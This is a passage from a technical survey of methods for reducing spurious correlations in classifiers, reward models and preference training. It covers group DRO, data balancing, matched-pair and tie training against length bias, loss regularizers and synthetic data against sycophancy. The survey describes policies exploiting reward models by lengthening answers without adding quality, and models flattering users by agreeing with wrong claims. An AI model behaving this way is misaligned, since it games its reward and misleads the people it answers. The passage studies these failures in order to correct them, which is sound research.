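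4. Update the model on the example, with the size of the update multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose two groups have losses that stay at 0.2 and 2.0, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After ten draws from each, the harder group's weight has risen from 0.5 to about 0.86. Once the model improves on the harder group, that group's weight grows more slowly and can fall again.

Group DRO also needs regularization. A network with almost no loss on any training example has minimized both the average loss and the worst group's loss, so the two objectives no longer differ. On CelebA with standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent. With a much stronger L2 penalty, ordinary training had 37.8 percent and group DRO had 86.7 percent.

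Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with balanced sampling, which they call upweighting. Group DRO scored 91.4 percent against 88.0 on Waterbirds, and 88.9 against 83.3 on CelebA. The gap was much larger on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Group DRO scored 77.7 percent on this dataset. Balanced sampling scored 64.8, which was worse than ordinary training, because it put too much emphasis on the smallest group.

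Group DRO can also over-correct. One version adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because models tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples. On Waterbirds, $C=2$ balanced the groups, but $C=4$ improved results for the small groups and worsened them for the large ones. If many of a group's labels are wrong, its loss stays high whatever useful pattern the model learns, so the algorithm keeps increasing that group's weight.

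### Simple balancing with careful tuning

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether group DRO was worth the trouble. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and dataset and ran each combination five times. Besides the three datasets above, they used CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and mentions of identities such as race or religion are the spurious feature. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent:

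| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, subsampling averages 82.2 and the other two repairs average 81.3. Negation words appear in only about 7 percent of the MultiNLI examples, so the spurious feature is too rare for a model to rely on alone. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing overcorrects for such a mild flaw and loses more useful learning than it gains.

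Ordinary training also did far better than in the earlier comparison, scoring 79.7 percent on CelebA rather than 47.8. Some of group DRO's advantage in earlier work probably came from less thorough tuning of the baseline.

Another test supports the explanation that the effect of the weights fades during training. Removing early stopping and strong L2 penalties lowered worst-group accuracy by 12 points for balanced sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. Subsampling was also about seven times faster per pass than group DRO. The researchers recommend trying subsampling first.

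All of these methods need group labels, which matter most for choosing the settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped by at least 10 points for every method, including those that never used group labels in training.

### Retraining the last layer

If a developer has group labels only for a small validation set, those labels can also train part of the model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network normally, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one on a small balanced set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA. This works because the network had already learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. When the researchers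 replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a normally trained network classified even its worse group about 94 percent correctly.

Last-layer retraining can fail if the earlier layers are the problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data and found that it could help the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious features.

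Later studies had reported gains even from retraining on data as unbalanced as the original. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the group balance of both the original training set and the retraining set, and found significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced. The benefit therefore comes from the balanced data, not the two-stage procedure. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which again suggests that fully balancing the groups can go too far.

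*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents a method that weights each example individually, using group labels only from the validation set. The method's worst-group accuracy matches or exceeds that of several methods that use group labels for all the training data.

Even a well-chosen repair lowers accuracy on ordinary cases, because the spurious feature helps there. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for a simple class of models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found one in models that read images and text. Fine-tuning with a larger share of corrective examples improved accuracy on spurious features that the models had not seen in training, but reduced it on ordinary images.

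### Groups of users and groups of prompts

In preference training, the groups are often people who want different answers. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on everyone's choices mostly learns the majority's preferences. To address this through the data, it continues training that model on the minority's preference pairs, which produces a second reward model for the minority. This requires a group label for every user in the training data.

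*TPO* (2026) changes the objective by extending group DRO to direct preference optimization. It lets the groups' shares vary only within a set distance of their shares in the training data, and also allows for changes in prompts and preferences within each group. If the distance for group shares is zero, no group gets extra weight, while a very large distance allows all the weight to go to the worst group. A developer can limit over-correction by choosing a smaller distance.

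In reinforcement learning, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) changes the advantage formula to compare each answer's reward only with rewards for the same kind of preference, so users whose preferences earn lower scores overall still provide a useful signal. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, so it needs no information about people. It then applies an idea for changing the objective to the data, by sampling more of the prompts that the policy has not yet solved.

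These methods show that rebalancing the data and reweighting the loss can both work with preference data, but they don't show which works better. Repeating Idrissi's experiment on reward models could answer that, with every method tuned equally and accuracy measured separately for each group of raters.

### Social bias in text

For text, a developer can also write the missing examples. Counterfactual augmentation copies a sentence, swaps the words that mark a group, and keeps the label. For example, "The nurse said she was tired" is copied with "he" in place of "she", and a job application signed Emily is copied with the name Jamal. Training on both versions removes the link between the group and the label in those examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses the same method to counter reward models' bias toward length and jargon.

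Counterfactual data augmentation requires a list of words to swap, but no information about who wrote or rated the text. It therefore misses groups that the text reveals only indirectly, such as through dialect. It also over-corrects when a difference between groups is real. Swapping the pronoun in a sentence about pregnancy usually makes it false, and some medical advice should depend on sex. Work such as *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) is meant to account for the surrounding text.

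The alternative is a loss term that equalizes scores between groups. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train a reward model on the usual pairs, each with a group label that comes from annotators or a classifier. For group $i$, let $q_i$ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. One version of their method, demographic parity, requires

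$$|q_1-q_i|\le\gamma_i\quad\text{for every group } i$$

where group 1 is a reference group and $\gamma_i$ is the gap the developer will tolerate. Training adds a penalty for any larger gap and raises the penalty while the gap persists, much as group DRO raises the weight of a group with high loss.

Choi and colleagues argue that balancing the data does not guarantee fairness, because even fair data can produce an unfair model. In their test on US census data about employment, the demographic-parity gap fell from 0.037 to 0.007 and accuracy rose from 87.7 to 88.9 percent. But the gap for equalized odds, which compares groups among cases with the same outcome, stayed at about 0.11. A developer has to choose which kind of equality to enforce. Their own guarantee also depends on data. It contains an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group,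 so halving that term takes four times as many examples from that group.

Equal averages can also be misleading. If a reward model predicts one group's choices with an average probability of 0.80 and another's with 0.65, it can satisfy the constraint by predicting the first group's choices less accurately. It could also favour men in questions about engineering and women in questions about nursing, and the two errors would cancel in the average. Swapped pairs would expose those errors because they compare scores for the same text with the group swapped.

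*BiasGRPO* (2026) avoids group labels by training a model to score how biased a sentence is and using that score as a reward. The scoring model learned from ratings supplied by language models, which the paper acknowledges risks circularity and inherited bias. A policy trained this way could also learn to avoid mentioning groups at all.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that, under certain assumptions, a model can separate the preferences that raters share from the spurious features that influence only some of them. If every rater has the same prejudice, a method that doesn't know the spurious feature can't correct for it, because nothing in the data distinguishes the prejudice from a genuine preference.

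## Repairing length and style bias with matched pairs or regularizers

A developer could address length bias by treating the pairs in which the shorter answer won as a rare group and giving them more weight. This is harder for style in general, because answers differ in length, headings, bold type, emojis and stock phrases all at once. Ten such features, each present or absent, make 1,024 groups, most of which would contain few examples. Researchers have therefore built pairs that vary the unwanted features while holding quality constant, or added terms to the loss that stop scores from tracking length.

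### How length gets into the score

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues describe two ways a preference model comes to rely on a spurious feature such as length. The feature may predict the winner directly, because raters pick the longer answer more often. It may instead correlate with real quality, because careful answers also tend to be long, which makes the two hard to separate in training.

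The theory behind both routes comes from an earlier paper. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed DPO for a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Take one feature for quality and one for length. In each pair, let $c$ be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and let $s$ be the winner's length minus the loser's. The margin is $\beta(\theta_c c+\theta_s s)$, where the weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ measure how far training has moved the model from the reference model. While margins are small, the logistic loss is close to a quadratic, and the weight on length that minimizes the average loss is

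$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s]-\mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]-\mathbb{E}[cs]^2}$$

The product $\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$ is the direct contribution to the weight, and it is positive if winners are longer on average. The product $\mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]$ is the contribution through quality, which the paper calls leakage. Because this second product is subtracted, a positive correlation between length and quality can push the weight below zero, so that the model favours short answers for no good reason.

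Suppose that length is the only feature, that the two answers always differ by 100 words, and that the longer one wins 70 percent of the time. In units of 100 words, $\mathbb{E}[s]$ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ is 1. With $\beta=1$, the weight on length is 0.8, and the model predicts that the longer answer will win 69 percent of the time. A million more pairs from the same raters would give a more precise estimate of the 70 percent but would not change it. The same holds for the full formula, since every term in it is an average over the distribution the data comes from.

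Moya and colleagues divide the error after deployment into a part that comes from having too few examples, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part that comes from a change in the spurious feature, which more data does not reduce. To a first approximation, the change in the objective is $\beta\theta_s/2$ times the change in $\mathbb{E}[s]$. A weight on length is therefore harmless as long as length keeps predicting the better answer. Reinforcement learning is likely to break that link, because a policy can add words without adding quality. In the paper's tests on a small neural network, accuracy with the spurious correlations reversed stayed at about 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

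The two products in the numerator can also cancel. Suppose raters respond only to quality, and the difference in length is on average $k$ times the difference in quality. Then $\mathbb{E}[s]=k\,\mathbb{E}[c]$ and $\mathbb{E}[cs]=k\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]$, so the weight on length is zero. Exact cancellation covers an important case, though the paper treats it as a rare exception. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality alone, and the model being trained can measure quality, then training on enough data gives length no weight.

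In the comments on the team's summary, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, one of the researchers nevertheless writes that spurious weights persist even when the labels perfectly match true quality. This requires a further condition, such as an uneven relation between length and quality, or a model that measures quality imperfectly and gains information from length. The second condition is realistic for language models. Still, raters do tend to choose longer answers, and that is the safer explanation of length bias.

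### Building pairs that separate length from quality

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, found a way to build such pairs without deciding in advance which features are spurious. RRM stands for robust reward model. They start from ordinary preference data and shuffle it twice, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four answers borrowed from other prompts. Three rules then supply the labels:

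- If both answers belong to the prompt, keep the human label.
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

Suppose the prompt asks how to remove a wine stain, and the two borrowed answers are a long, bulleted history of the French Revolution and one sentence about tax deadlines. Neither helps with the stain, so the label is a tie. A reward model that scores by length or formatting would rank one far above the other and incur a loss. Six answers make 15 pairs, so each original pair yields up to 14 new ones. Eight of these match one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and the other six match two borrowed answers and are labeled ties.

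The extra pairs raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6 to 84.2 percent on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with DPO, one on labels from the original reward model and one on labels from the repaired model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges a policy's answers against reference answers, the first policy had a length-controlled win rate of 33.5 percent and the second had 52.5 percent. This win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's bias toward long answers.

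However, a flexible reward model trained on RRM's pairs could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same low score and still favour longer answers among relevant ones. Preventing this requires pairs in which both answers address the prompt.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made matched pairs by sampling 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. One set of rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. The other kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing or replacing details. A classifier then discarded rewrites that had altered the wrong property.

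Next they looked for pairs in which length had decided the outcome. They scored each pair with a reward model, replaced an answer with versions of other lengths, and counted how often the model reversed its choice. They classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of the comparisons reversed, which was true of 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47 percent.

Suppose the reward model scored a long answer A above a shorter answer B, but scored B higher once A had been cut to the same length. Kim and colleagues add the shortened A and B to the training data, with B marked as better. They also pair A with a version of the same length but worse content, with A marked as better. The first pair removes the reward for length, and the second trains the model to distinguish better content. Together these rules produced 412,286 training pairs. The label favoring B comes from a reward model's scores and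 no person has confirmed it, so if that model scores content badly, its errors pass into the new data.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time, which gives pairs with a known winner. Like RRM, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. It keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

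Each kind of pair compensates for a weakness of the other. When a language model makes an answer clearer, it may also make it longer, so training on the improved answers could teach the reward model a new preference for length. Attaching the same two answers to an unrelated question and labeling them a tie teaches it that extra length has no value in itself. In the team's tests, every version trained with ties was more robust than one trained only on improved and damaged answers.

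With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base for a reward model that takes both answers as input together, RewardBench accuracy was 81.2 percent for ordinary training, 82.5 percent for RRM and 87.8 percent for Crome. Most of Crome's gain came from questions about safety and reasoning, and with Qwen2.5-7B as the base, it scored 3 points below RRM on the hardest chat questions. Some of the gain may also have come from using Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers, since Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote them.

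Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties made by paraphrasing an answer, which seems the most natural way to change style alone. They warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content, and that its changes in style may not resemble those in the answers a reward model scores in use. Ties built with unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. But on reWordBench, which tests whether rankings survive changes such as added punctuation or irrelevant text, the best ties came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style.

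### Why a tie acts as a penalty

Moya and colleagues use ties alone, and need no special label for them. They pick the winner of each tie at random and add the pair to the ordinary DPO data. Let $m$ be the model's margin on such a pair. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

$$\ell(m)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]=\log\!\big(e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}\big)$$

For small $m$, the sum in the last bracket is about $2+m^2/4$, and so

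$$\ell(m)\approx\log 2+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

The constant $\log 2$ has no effect on training, so the loss acts as a penalty of about $m^2/8$ on any margin $m$ between the scores of two answers that deserve the same score. The approximation is good up to a margin of about 1, where the exact penalty is 0.120 rather than 0.125. For large margins, the exact penalty grows more slowly than $m^2/8$, by about half a point for each extra point of margin.

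The two answers have equal quality, so $c$ is zero and the margin comes entirely from the spurious feature. If they differ by $d$ in length, then $m=\beta\theta_s d$, and the penalty becomes $\beta^2\theta_s^2d^2/8$. This is an L2 penalty on the weight for length alone. Ties therefore don't directly shrink the weight on quality, whereas the ordinary L2 penalty, which the work on group bias used to keep margins from growing, shrinks every weight.

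Randomly labelled pairs pull the model's margin between the two answers towards zero on average. Suppose the model gives the longer answer a margin of 2. If the random label marks the longer answer as better, the loss is 0.13 and the update widens the margin with a strength of 0.12. If the label marks the shorter answer as better, the loss is 2.13 and the update narrows the margin with a strength of 0.88.

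The theory also predicts how far ties reduce the weight. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, $v$ their average squared difference in length, and $v_{\text{tie}}$ the same average for ties. If length is the only feature, the weight shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\alpha v}{\alpha v+(1-\alpha)v_{\text{tie}}}$$

In the example with a weight of 0.8, the weight falls to 0.56 if 30 percent of the data is ties that also differ by 100 words. It falls to 0.25 if the ties differ by about 224 words, which makes the squared difference five times as large. A few ties with a large difference in length can therefore lower the weight more than many with a small one. With several features, the proof also assumes that the ties don't strengthen the effect of the remaining correlations.

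A developer could instead add pairs in which the shorter answer really is better. These pairs reduce the bias faster than ties do, but they can overshoot. If they replaced 30 percent of the data in the same example, the longer answer would win 49 percent of all pairs and the weight would be about −0.04. If they made up half of the data, the longer answer would win only 35 percent of all pairs and the weight would be −0.6, a strong bias towards short answers. In this simple case, ties can only shrink the weight towards zero, so adding the wrong number of them matters less.

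*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* argues that ties also reduce the weight on features that nobody has listed, as long as the two answers differ in them. By contrast, to build pairs in which the better answer is shorter, plainer or less flattering, a developer has to name and measure each feature. The post also considers inspecting each near-tie closely and labelling the slightly better answer, but warns that spurious features distort this sort of judgement. A rater who leans even a little towards long answers would put the bias back.

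A reader of the post objected that changing the data to weaken a correlation is a kind of cheating, and asked how it would help when a human judge can be fooled. The reply conceded that ties do not solve the problem of finding answers of equal quality. Ties can move a model away from what impresses a hurried judge and towards what a careful judge approves, but no further. This limit is mild for length, since a person can usually check whether two answers contain the same information, but it matters much more for persuasive errors.

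Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an artificial task of recommending one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determine a hotel's value. Spurious features (building age, lobby size and number of employees) do not affect it, but were almost perfectly correlated with it in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92 percent of the time on similar data, 74 percent when the spurious features were random, and 64 percent when their correlation with value was reversed. With 30 percent ties in the training data, the figures were 92, 83 and 87 percent.

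The models trained with ties saw more examples, which might explain some of the gain but not all of it. A second set of ties, equally large but with less contrast in the spurious features, gave only 77 percent on the reversed test. However, hotels with separate fields for value and decoration are much easier to match than two essays, and the researchers list constructing ties automatically as an open problem.

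### Choosing ties by margin

The penalty $m^2/8$ suggests a way to save data. If a model already gives both answers in a tie the same score, then $m$ is zero and training on the pair changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* turns this into a procedure:

1. Train a model on the ordinary preference pairs.
2. Make a pool of candidate ties, for example by taking preferred answers and changing only their spurious features.
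3. Run the trained model and the reference model on each candidate and record the margin.
4. Keep the ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.
5. Train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

Moya and colleagues compare this with a more exact method that estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much the model's overall reliance on spurious features would fall if that tie were added. Influence depends on the size of the margin and on whether the tie pushes against the spurious weights that matter most. Some ties increase reliance instead. Computing influence requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, while computing a margin requires only a forward pass, the calculation by which a model scores a text.

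If the differences between the tied answers follow a Gaussian distribution with the same structure as the training data, the expected influence of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 has about twelve times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5. Under that assumption, no other rule that uses only margins does better on average, at least when the ties' total weight is small.

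The experiments used larger weights, and selection still helped. In a simple model with known features, 100 selected ties worked about as well as 300 random ones. On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1 percent with 500 selected ties and 74.6 percent with 500 random ones. In a second task, which concerned style, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. The safe answers usually contained more emojis in training, but they contained fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4 percent with 500 selected ties and 59.3 percent with 500 random ones. Choosing ties by margin did about as well as choosing them by estimated influence on the hotel task, and somewhat better on the emoji task.

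The researchers controlled the features, so all of these ties were true ties, or nearly so. On real answers, a large margin might also mean that one answer is better and the pair was mislabelled as a tie. Selecting by margin would then pick the mislabelled pairs first and teach the model to ignore real quality. A developer with an imperfect pool should probably have people check the selected ties, which is practical because there are few of them.

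### Changing the loss instead

Changing the objective doesn't require new answers, but each method assumes something about the shape of the bias. The simplest assumption is that the bias is linear, so every extra token raises the score by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, attribute one such method to Singhal and colleagues (2023), who subtract a fixed amount per token from the reward.

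For DPO, Park and colleagues (2024) put a length term in the loss itself. The formula follows from the usual derivation. If the policy maximizes $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ now stands for the penalty per token, then solving for $r$ adds $\alpha|y|$ to the standard expression. The loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

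Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the winner is 100 tokens longer. The new term adds 1 to the margin, so before any training the loss already gives the winner a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Length accounts for part of the rater's choice, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. If the winner is instead 100 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 1, and the first update is 2.7 times as strong as when the winner is longer. The method therefore works much like giving more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. The correction is exact if $\alpha$ equals the amount by which each extra token raises the log-odds that raters prefer an answer, and too strong if $\alpha$ is larger.

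SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, assumes that the distortion is a multiple of length. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers have larger totals. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average per token:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

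The constant $\gamma$ is a target that the margin has to exceed. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 100-token answer totals −50 and a 300-token answer totals −150, but dividing by length gives both the same average. The policy can then no longer widen the margin through the number of tokens alone. The division corrects the formula but not the labels, so if raters chose the longer of two equally good answers, SimPO still trains the policy to make that answer more likely. In GRPO, dividing by length created a bias, so a developer can't treat it as a general remedy.

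ODIN, by Chen and colleagues (2024), works on the reward model, which gets two output layers, or heads. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict the raters' choices. The main terms of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r_Q+r_L)+\lambda\Big(\big|\mathrm{corr}(r_Q,|y|)\big|-\mathrm{corr}(r_L,|y|)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and corr is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Training pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards 1. The policy then trains on the quality score alone. The length head gives the model somewhere to put the raters' preference for long answers, so the quality head doesn't have to explain it. But the correlation detects only straight-line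 relations. If scores rose up to 200 tokens and fell symmetrically after that, the correlation could be zero while the score still depended on length.

Zhao and colleagues address this with FiMi-RM, which learns the curve. They first train an ordinary reward model, with its bias intact. A small network $f$ then receives only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward as well as it can. After that, the two models take turns, eight steps at a time, with these losses:

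$$\mathcal{L}_{f}=-\big|\mathrm{corr}\big(r,f(|y|)\big)\big|,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{r}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}+\big|\mathrm{corr}\big(r,f(|y|)\big)\big|$$

The small network fits a curve of any shape relating length to reward, and the reward model learns to remove that relation while still predicting the raters' choices. For the ordinary reward model, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly.

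A fixed penalty per token can go wrong when the length bias levels off. Suppose the bias adds one point over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards. A penalty of 0.01 per token removes the bias for short answers, but it takes three points from a 300-token answer that had gained only one. A smaller penalty would treat long answers more fairly but leave most of the bias among short ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with the fixed penalty and with ODIN, using Anthropic's HH dataset. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward model agreed with raters on 80.7 percent of pairs where they preferred the longer answer and 56.9 percent where they preferred the shorter one. ODIN narrowed the gap, to 78.6 and 59.5 percent, and FiMi-RM narrowed it further, to 73.6 and 65.7 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed. Zhao and colleagues then relabelled preference pairs with each reward model and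 trained policies on them with DPO. FiMi-RM's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2 percent with answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 58.6 percent and 254 tokens for the ordinary model's policy and 58.9 percent and 244 tokens for ODIN's.

The test of the fixed penalty may have been unfair, because the penalty moved the reward model's two accuracies by only about 1 and 2 points, which suggests its coefficient was too small to remove much bias. The answers in these experiments were mostly under 300 tokens, so the curve could look different for the much longer answers of current models. All of these methods also push the relation between score and length towards zero, even though some questions need long answers.

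An information-theoretic regularizer avoids any assumption about shape. Its loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}+\lambda\,I(r;|y|)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between score and length. Mutual information measures every kind of statistical dependence and is zero only if the two quantities are independent. The practical difficulty is that a program has to estimate it from a limited number of examples, and a poor estimate can miss some of the dependence. Srivastava and colleagues mention a related method, by Wang and colleagues (2025), that penalizes differences between whole distributions. It too requires the developer to specify the spurious features in advance.

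A regularizer needs a measure of each feature it penalizes, which is its main practical difference from matched pairs labeled as ties. For length alone, the two methods do nearly the same thing, and the regularizer takes less work because a program can count tokens. For style, the developer would need a measure and a penalty for each feature, while a varied set of ties can cover many features together.

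### Matched pairs and ODIN in one experiment

Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of repair in one setup. They rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and compared it with two reward models trained on their matched pairs, one starting from OpenLLaMA-3B and the other from the unrepaired reward model. They trained a policy against each reward model with PPO. The table gives accuracy on the first version of RewardBench, accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, and the policy's results on AlpacaEval against Llama-2-7B-chat. All figures except length are percentages.

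| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Policy's length-controlled win rate | Policy's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 48.6 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 2,048 |
| ODIN (objective) | 49.6 | 46.3 | 12.2 | 1,026 |
| Matched pairs, from OpenLLaMA-3B (data) | 48.6 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 1,072 |
| Matched pairs, from the unrepaired model (data) | 50.6 | 49.3 | 37.2 | 1,118 |

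In this comparison, changing the data clearly worked better than changing the objective. Matched pairs and ODIN both roughly halved the length of the policy's answers, but matched pairs nearly doubled the win rate, while ODIN's win rate fell below that of the unrepaired model.

Given the reward models' own scores, it is unclear why the repaired models' policies improved so much. Guessing would give 50 percent in both accuracy columns, and none of the four models did much better than that on RewardBench. When people preferred the shorter answer, the unrepaired model was wrong about three quarters of the time and the repaired ones about half the time. The repaired models had largely stopped favouring length, but there is little sign that they had learned to judge quality instead.

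The comparison also favored matched pairs, which added more than 400,000 comparisons written by GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than OpenLLaMA-3B. Some of the benefit may have come from what GPT-4o-mini had learned about good answers, and ODIN was trained without this data. A fairer test would give ODIN the same rewritten answers or limit both methods to the original data. The results also depended on how much of the model was fine-tuned. When Kim and colleagues trained the unrepaired model on the same pairs with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, its accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs stayed at 24.8 percent.

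Each of the other experiments compares only data changes or only objective changes. Zhao and colleagues compare three changes to the objective, Srivastava and colleagues compare Crome with RRM, and *Selective Tie Learning* compares selected ties with random ones. None of them compares ties with length-regularized DPO or SimPO, even though all three methods can use the same preference pairs and start training from the same model. The derivation of the tie penalty implies that if the ties differ only in length and the bias is linear in length, ties and a well-tuned length term should perform about equally well. Ties should do better only when the test also varies features that the length term does not measure.

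## Repairing sycophancy with counter-examples or penalties

Sycophancy is harder to penalize than length because a program can't measure flattery the way it counts words. It could check whether an answer agrees with the user, but agreement is often right, so penalizing it would also penalize correct answers. A repair for sycophancy therefore has to change how a model responds when users are wrong while mostly preserving how it responds when they are right.

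Suppose a model correctly adds 48, 37 and 15 to get 100, and the user replies, "I'm an accountant, and it's 90." The model should keep its answer. In another conversation, the model answers 90, and the user points out that 8 + 7 + 5 is 20, so the model should have carried a 2 instead of a 1. Here the model should switch to 100.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, express this difference as two requirements. Let $Q$ be the question, $C$ the evidence in the prompt, $C'$ evidence for the opposite answer, and $P$ social pressure, such as a claim to be an expert. A policy $\pi$ should satisfy

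$$\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)=\pi(\cdot\mid\varnothing,C,Q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)\neq\pi(\cdot\mid P,C',Q)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no pressure. The equation on the left is pressure independence: the accountant's job title should not change the answer. The one on the right is evidence responsiveness: the point about carrying should. A model that ignored everything users told it would be perfectly independent of pressure and useless at taking corrections.

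### Synthetic counter-examples

An early repair changed only the data. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". They put each claim into a template in which an invented professor agrees or disagrees with it, then asks the model's opinion. The correct reply depends only on whether the claim is true, and the professor's view is independent of that, so a model cannot lower its loss by following the professor.

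Training on these counter-examples works only if the model can tell whether the claim is true. If it can't, the correct replies will seem to agree and disagree with the professor at random, and the model may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore showed each model the claims without the professor's view and dropped the ones that model got wrong, so each model had its own training set, drawn from the same 100,000 examples.

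They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had 8 to 540 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps. On questions of opinion, the models then repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10.0 percent less often. They also tested the models on absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before fine-tuning, the models rejected these sums when asked neutrally but tended to accept them when the user did. Afterwards, the larger models rejected them almost every time. The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained without the filter. The smallest model accepted every wrong sum with or without the filter, perhaps because it had only been guessing whether the claims were true.

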